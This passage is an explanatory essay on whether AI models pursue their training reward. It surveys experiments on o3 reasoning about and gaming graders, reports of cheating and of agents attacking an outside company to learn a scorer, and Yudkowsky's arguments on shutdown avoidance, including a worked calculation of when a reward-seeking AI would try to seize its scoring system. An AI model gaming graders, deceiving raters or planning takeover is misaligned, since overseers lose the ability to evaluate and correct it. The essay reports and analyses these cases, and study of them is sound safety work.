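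The evidence is still far from complete. The trend comes from one training run of one model, without the safety training that developers normally add, and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times before the results became reliable, so a small gap in another model might only mean the method had failed. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in ways nobody measured.

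Some people doubt that models pursue a grader's approval. In a LessWrong exchange under *Models may behave differently in graded episodes, a tirade*, one participant describes Anthropic's Claude Opus as "obeying an overpowering urge" instead of pursuing a goal such as satisfying the user, because Opus hardly ever does the other things such a goal would lead it to do. Another participant responds by citing experiments by Højmark and colleagues. These make a fixed urge to finish tasks an unlikely explanation for o3's behavior, since such an urge would not depend on what the grader rewards. They do not rule out an urge, present only in some situations, to do whatever graders seem to like.

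### Models that reason about their graders

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some mention their graders unprompted. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) calls this kind of reasoning metagaming and reports that it increased during the same o3 training run. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring it out, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, and took a final action meant to satisfy the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. In one example, which the researchers picked for its clarity, the model disregarded a user's request for an odd number when accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones.

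Such reasoning seems to be much rarer in everyday use. A comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that a human reviewer confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding work and about 0.03 per cent of replies in a sample from ChatGPT. The commenter suspects that these figures are underestimates and would expect higher ones from the time of o3.

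A model can also represent its grader without writing anything about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on two models. During Claude Opus 4.8's training, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, including some where neither the task nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5's internal states differed between tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Fable 5's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so it had evidently been using that representation to score well.

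Knowing about a grader is different from acting for its approval. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a paper on what happens when training rewards misbehaviour, measures the two separately. In its tests, users claim to be one of the model's graders, and a second language model reads the first one's private reasoning. The second model records whether the reasoning mentions the grader and whether it gives the grader as a reason to answer. These can differ, since a model could mention the grader only to dismiss the user's claim as a trick. The second model also records any suspicion that the conversation is a test.

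Models can also be wrong about what a grader rewards. OpenAI's research blog post on metagaming describes how a model may realise that it is in a safety test but conclude that the test rewards obedience, when it actually rewards refusing dangerous instructions. Such a model would score badly despite trying to score well, and someone who looked only at the result might decide that it did not care about its score.

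Models have also tried to game scorers in outside evaluations. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, detected a higher rate of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In August it reported on OpenAI agents that had attacked an outside company during a security test, apparently to find out how the test's scorer worked.

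### From gaming a grader to pursuing the loss

A model can game a grader by habit. If skipping a difficult test has often led to a high reward, reinforcement learning may teach a model the rule "skip difficult tests", which it can follow without representing a grader. Such a model would resemble the forager that eats sweet things. Højmark and colleagues make the same distinction between reward hacking, which is a kind of behaviour, and reward-seeking, which is a reason for behaving. Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore weak evidence about what it pursues, unless its behaviour also changes when its beliefs about the scorer change.

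Pursuing a grader's approval is also not quite the same as pursuing the training loss. In reinforcement learning, the grader's verdict is one input to a formula that determines how the parameters change. Language models have usually been trained for a long time on cross-entropy before reinforcement learning, and none of these experiments found a model choosing its words to lower its cross-entropy. The claim that o3 pursued its reward can only mean that it pursued what it believed a grader would approve of.

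A model might please its graders because it values their approval, or only because it expects its developers to change it if it gets a bad grade. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, and their method cannot distinguish them. It is also hard to tell them apart by reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI reports that by the end of the o3 run, the model's reasoning had become so elaborate that in some scenarios researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

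Observing models outside training would separate these possibilities better. When a model writes code for a customer, usually nothing grades the code or updates the model's parameters, so the model has no training reward to gain. A model that knew this and valued only the recorded score would have no reason to do the work well, but a model that had learned to satisfy an imagined grader might behave as it did in training, much as people enjoy sweet food that contains no calories. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, and point out that a model might reason about graders when it writes code but rely on simpler habits in conversation.

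## Whether it is bad news if an AI does not pursue its loss

Yudkowsky concludes from item 16 only that proposals fail if they expect hard training on a loss built from a simple concept to produce perfect inner alignment. For example, a company that wants an AI to keep people healthy might collect millions of medical cases, score the network's advice by how many healthy years patients gain, and train until the score stops rising. It might then put the network in charge of a country's hospitals, assuming that the network now wants people to have healthy years.

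Item 16 removes this assumption. The network might pursue healthy years, but it might instead pursue good test results or patients' gratitude, if these correlated with healthy years in the training cases. The company has lost its reason to trust the AI, but it has not yet learned that the AI will harm anyone, since a system that pursued patients' gratitude might run hospitals well.

### From item 16 to catastrophe

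Yudkowsky is not worried about small imperfections. In the preamble to his list, which MIRI hosts on its website, he says he would accept a powerful AI that did some enormous engineering task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. The catastrophe he predicts is that nobody survives. To get there from item 16, he needs further claims, which he mostly defends elsewhere in the list:

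- AI systems will become far more capable than people and able to gain power without human help.
- Almost any goal will give such a system reasons to avoid being switched off and to take control of resources. In his example, an AI can't bring the coffee if it's dead.
- Developers will not notice the wrong goal in time, because present methods shape outward behaviour and provide no general way to install or verify a particular property inside a system.
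- People will get no second attempt after the first serious failure.
- Somebody will build such a system, because powerful companies and governments that hold back only delay the others.

The forecast depends heavily on how probable these claims are. If someone accepts item 16 and gives each of the five claims a probability of 80 per cent, assuming that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it is about 77 per cent. These figures describe only this route to catastrophe, which could also happen in other ways.

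Developers could block the route by building an AI that lets people correct it even though its goals differ from theirs. Yudkowsky thinks accepting correction runs counter to goal-directed reasoning. He reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't actively try to get shut down.

### Why pursuing the reward would not help

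Yudkowsky's items 18 to 20 imply that an AI that did pursue its recorded reward would be lethal too, partly because it could deceive or replace its raters. He says more generally in item 19 that there is no known way to aim a system at particular things in the world by training it on its sensor readings and rewards. For example, nobody knows what a webcam would have to show to guarantee that people outside its view are safe.

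A simple calculation shows how the danger could stay hidden. Suppose an AI cares only about its score, which can reach 100 points a day, and honest work earns it 90. If it tries to take over the scoring system, it succeeds with probability p and gets 100 points every day. If it fails, people switch it off and it gets nothing. Trying is worthwhile when

100 × p > 90

so p must be greater than 0.9. An AI with a 10 per cent chance of success would expect only 10 points a day from an attempt, so it would go on working honestly. Its developers would see good behaviour until it became capable enough to win. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in item 14, where he says that a real option to kill and replace the programmers may first appear when the AI is already dangerous.

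The calculation explains why the AI would take control of the score, but not why it would kill anyone. Yudkowsky answers that people left alive might take back control.

He therefore expects disaster whether or not an AI pursues its reward. This is consistent, because he thinks only a tiny fraction of possible goals are safe. But if items 18 to 20 are right, item 16 is not bad news by itself. An AI that does not adopt its reward as a goal has avoided one lethal goal, and its safety depends on which goals it pursues instead.

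### Reward as a tool

Alex Turner, who prefers to compare AI training with learning within a lifetime rather than with evolution, expects that an AI will not pursue its loss. He considers this desirable because an AI that mainly valued its own reward would not value people. He says developers should stop searching for a reward that would be safe to maximise and concentrate on how training changes a system's thinking.

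In his view, a loss or reward is a tool for making such changes, not a statement of a goal. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, only because this makes the next step easier to teach.

REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, fits this description. After an action, it changes each parameter θ by

ε · R · ∂(ln p)/∂θ

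where p is the probability that the network gave to the action, R is the reward that followed and ε is the learning rate. If R is 2 instead of 1, the change is twice as large. The reward determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces an action, and nothing in the formula tells the network to want R.

Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Suppose the robot later discovers what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would strengthen its tendency to press buttons and would eventually collect less rubbish. A robot that had come to care about putting rubbish in bins would therefore have a reason to leave the button alone.

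This account may not cover every kind of training. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, reports that the writer gwern argued against Turner that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms optimise for reward. Turner later specified that he meant algorithms that adjust a system's choices directly, without using a model of the world to plan. AlphaZero, which searches for moves likely to win, fits gwern's description better.

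Turner has also withdrawn one of his arguments. He had assumed that an AI would form other values before it had a concept of reward, as children come to love their friends before they hear about the brain's reward circuitry. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect ordinary training to make reward an AI's main goal. The o3 experiments described earlier are some evidence against that prediction, since the late checkpoint usually gave up a task when it believed that its grader rewarded honesty instead.

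Even if Turner is right about reward, training can produce dangerous values. He imagines a developer who wants bananas and an AI that cares about fruit in general. The AI pretends to care about bananas, then kills everyone and makes a lot of fruit. He also argues that an AI that acquires a value early will try to steer its later training to keep that value. This would help a developer who had instilled a good value, but the fruit-loving AI would have the same reason to protect its love of fruit.

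### Predicting what training produces

Turner admits that nobody can yet claim to know how to make a superintelligent AI reliably learn values compatible with human ones. Zack Davis's fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy* is largely about whether developers could learn to predict an AI's values. Its pessimist, Doomimir, uses human evolution to refute the idea that training on a reward produces a system that pursues that reward. Its optimist, Simplicia, agrees that the idea is dumb. But she denies that this leaves developers only two options, a system that pursues its loss and kills them or an unpredictable one that also kills them.

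Doomimir and Simplicia disagree about what failures of selective breeding show. In one of Doomimir's examples, breeders chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop and got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. Suppose a coop has ten hens that each lay 5 eggs a week. One becomes a bully and lays 6, but the other nine then lay only 4 each. The coop's total falls from 50 to 42, yet a breeder who picks the best layer will pick the bully. Simplicia replies that such results surprise only breeders who have not thought carefully about what they are selecting. A breeder who compared whole coops would have avoided this problem.

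She also thinks AI developers have much finer control than natural selection had, because they can show a language model billions of examples of the output they want, which leaves fewer ways to succeed by accident.

When developers then use reinforcement learning, they often subtract a penalty from the reward if the model moves too far from its earlier behaviour. For one answer, the penalty is

β · ln(p_new / p_old)

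where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of the answer before and after this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the old model gave an answer half the time and the new one always gives it, the penalty is about 0.7β. If the old model gave it one time in a million, the penalty is about 13.8β. Bizarre ways of getting a high reward therefore become expensive.

This is a real restraint, but it depends on how unusual an answer is, regardless of its consequences, so a model could still do great harm with ordinary sentences. Simplicia also assumes that developers use only a little reinforcement learning after a model has learned from text, and her argument weakens as they use more.

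Doomimir answers that trained models seem good because developers trained them to seem good. He supposes that people can survive only if developers get 100 bits of information into an AI's goals, so a random goal would have about one chance in 10³⁰ of being safe. He thinks present methods might supply a few of those bits. Neither character can measure the number of bits. Training text contains far more than 100 bits about what people want, so Doomimir has to claim that hardly any of it affects what the system pursues. Simplicia suspects that more goals would be safe than he thinks, and that an approximation of human values might preserve much of what matters.

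### How far behaviour may drift

In their argument about natural selection, Kaj Sotala and leogao disagreed partly about how far an AI's behaviour would drift from its developers' intentions when conditions change. Sotala accepts the weak argument, that it may drift by some unknown amount, which gives developers a reason to find out how much and prepare for it. He rejects the strong argument, that it will by default drift catastrophically far. leogao thinks the weak argument is enough to predict a sharp left turn, because some drives do not specify actions. A drive to breathe always produces much the same behaviour, but curiosity, altruism and the fear of death can lead to entirely new behaviour when people learn something new. For most of history, nobody could do much to eradicate a disease. Then people worked out how diseases spread, manufactured vaccines, set up international bodies and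 eliminated smallpox. An outside observer might have thought that humans had suddenly acquired a drive to eradicate diseases.

Sotala replies that ancient people would have easily understood the eradication of smallpox. If someone had told them about magicians who destroyed a disease for ever, those who had lost relatives to it might have cheered. He thinks a sharp left turn should make a species' later values unrecognisable to its ancestors. If an AI extended its drives to new situations as humans did with smallpox, he says, people would generally still be happy with the result.

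The example supports Sotala on one point, that a dramatic change in behaviour need not be for the worse. But ancient people would have approved of the campaign because they shared the drives behind it. Developers would have the same reason to approve of an AI's changed behaviour only if they shared its drives. leogao describes an AI that has always wanted to make tiny metal squiggles and pleases people only because they can switch it off. Once they cannot, it kills them and makes squiggles. As in the human case, its drive has not changed. Developers cannot learn from the human case which kind of drive their training has produced.

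*The Evolution Argument Sucks* does not object to a still weaker claim, that selecting systems by some criterion can produce goals other than satisfying that criterion as well as possible. It holds that evolution can show about this much, and that broad comparisons lose their value when direct evidence is available. For example, the fact that most wars kill fewer than a million people is a reasonable starting point for guessing how many the next war will kill, but it would be absurd to use it to estimate the casualties of a war already under way.

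A commenter on the essay restates the argument without evolution, saying that a low loss does not show how a system achieves it, so nobody can confidently predict the system's behaviour outside training without studying it further. This version is sound, and it counts against confident optimism as much as confident pessimism. Direct evidence is also limited, because the systems researchers have studied so far could not take power from everyone, and developers still have to extrapolate to systems that could.

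### Values that are partly right

Soares claims that an AI which valued goodness only in the way humans value fitness would make a poor future. This relies on his point that similar goals lead to very different outcomes when pursued to extremes. If he is right, even a fairly small mismatch between the AI's goals and goodness could ruin the future.

A hypothetical AI looks after the residents of a care home and values the number of contented messages it receives. In training it has only the first three options below.

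| Option | Benefit to residents | Contented messages |
|---|---|---|
| Send reminders about medicine | 2 | 10 |
| Talk with residents | 5 | 30 |
| Arrange family visits | 8 | 50 |
| Write the messages itself | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Those three options rank in the same order by benefit and by messages, so the AI arranges visits. When the fourth option is available, the AI chooses it instead. Giving the AI some concern for the residents may not be enough to prevent this. If it counts each unit of benefit as equal to 100 messages, family visits are worth 8 × 100 + 50 = 850, far below the fourth option's million.

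Soares compares such inventions to contraception and jokes that an AI might make "goodness-condoms", which would let it get what it wanted without producing anything good. He says it is no comfort that natural selection never wanted anything from humans, because an AI might likewise find human wishes too confused to count as clear goals, and would have no particular reason to care about them anyway.

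The care-home AI could arrange visits and write messages as well, unless the two compete for the same resources. When they do compete, the result depends on how its values add up. Suppose it divides 100 units of resources, gives x to people and 100 − x to its other goal, and puts only 1 per cent of its weight on people. If each unit is always worth the same to it, it maximises

0.01 · x + 0.99 · (100 − x)

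and gives people nothing. If additional units matter less and less, it might instead maximise

0.01 · ln(x) + 0.99 · ln(100 − x)

and give people 1 unit. One per cent of the resources of a very advanced civilisation could support a great many people. Soares's conclusion is therefore stronger for AIs that want ever more of one thing than for AIs whose wants are partly satisfied. But the resources would help people only if the AI's idea of helping them were close to theirs, which is the sort of match Soares doubts.

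### Whether niceness is easier to instil

Some people think an AI does not have to share most human values as long as it is kind. It might have no taste for human art or jokes but still respect what others want. Yudkowsky accepts that humans can behave like this. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he asked Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens whose society he found objectionable. He granted that Fridman, being nice, would not simply slaughter them to escape.

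In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues against expecting something similar from AI, but first sets out the case for it. The case is that an AI that grows up among other agents might do best if it actually cares about them, particularly if developers reward cooperation. Humans are some evidence for this. People are good at detecting those who only pretend to care, and the pretenders do worse. This may be why selection has not turned everyone into a sociopath.

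Soares answers that kindness helped human ancestors by making them trustworthy allies, and that an AI could gain trust in other ways, such as building a reputation for honesty, making its thinking easy to inspect, or merging with its allies. This shows that kindness is not necessary for gaining trust, but human ancestors also had some alternatives, such as reputation, and still became fairly kind. His better argument is that kindness depends on many details, including how far to adopt other people's aims, how long to stay patient and what counts as cheating. An AI that settled these differently might be kind in a sense that people would not recognise. For instance, an AI that wanted to satisfy everyone's preferences might change people so that they were easier to satisfy.

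He also suspects that human empathy depends on an accident of brain design. If people understand others with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, imagining someone else's pain can easily become painful. An AI might understand others' pain very well through separate machinery without finding it painful. He offers this only as an example of how two minds could respond differently to the same training.

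Soares argues that even an AI that became kind might change its mind on reflection. It could notice that it is kind only when it sees a smiling face on camera, then resolve the inconsistency by dropping kindness altogether. But in his human example, someone who enjoys mocking outsiders has a slight doubt about it, thinks it over and stops. Soares uses this example to show that a small difference in how a mind reflects can have large effects. That is plausible, but it gives no reason to expect that the effects will usually be bad.

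Two commenters on *Niceness is unnatural* accept much of this but are less pessimistic. One agrees that niceness will not appear by default but thinks it may still have an attractor basin, a range of starting points from which a mind would tend to become and remain nice. The other suggests that if researchers understood the drives that make humans kind, they could adapt them for an AI without copying them exactly. Both would require deliberate work by developers, and the second would also require knowledge of the brain that nobody has yet.

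*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, another question on LessWrong, reports Paul Christiano's more modest claim that AI will quite plausibly be at least somewhat nice to people, much as people are somewhat nice to animals. Soares and Yudkowsky have both replied, but the person asking felt that the matter was unresolved. The comparison with animals is only mildly encouraging, since people set aside nature reserves for some animals but keep billions of others in factory farms.
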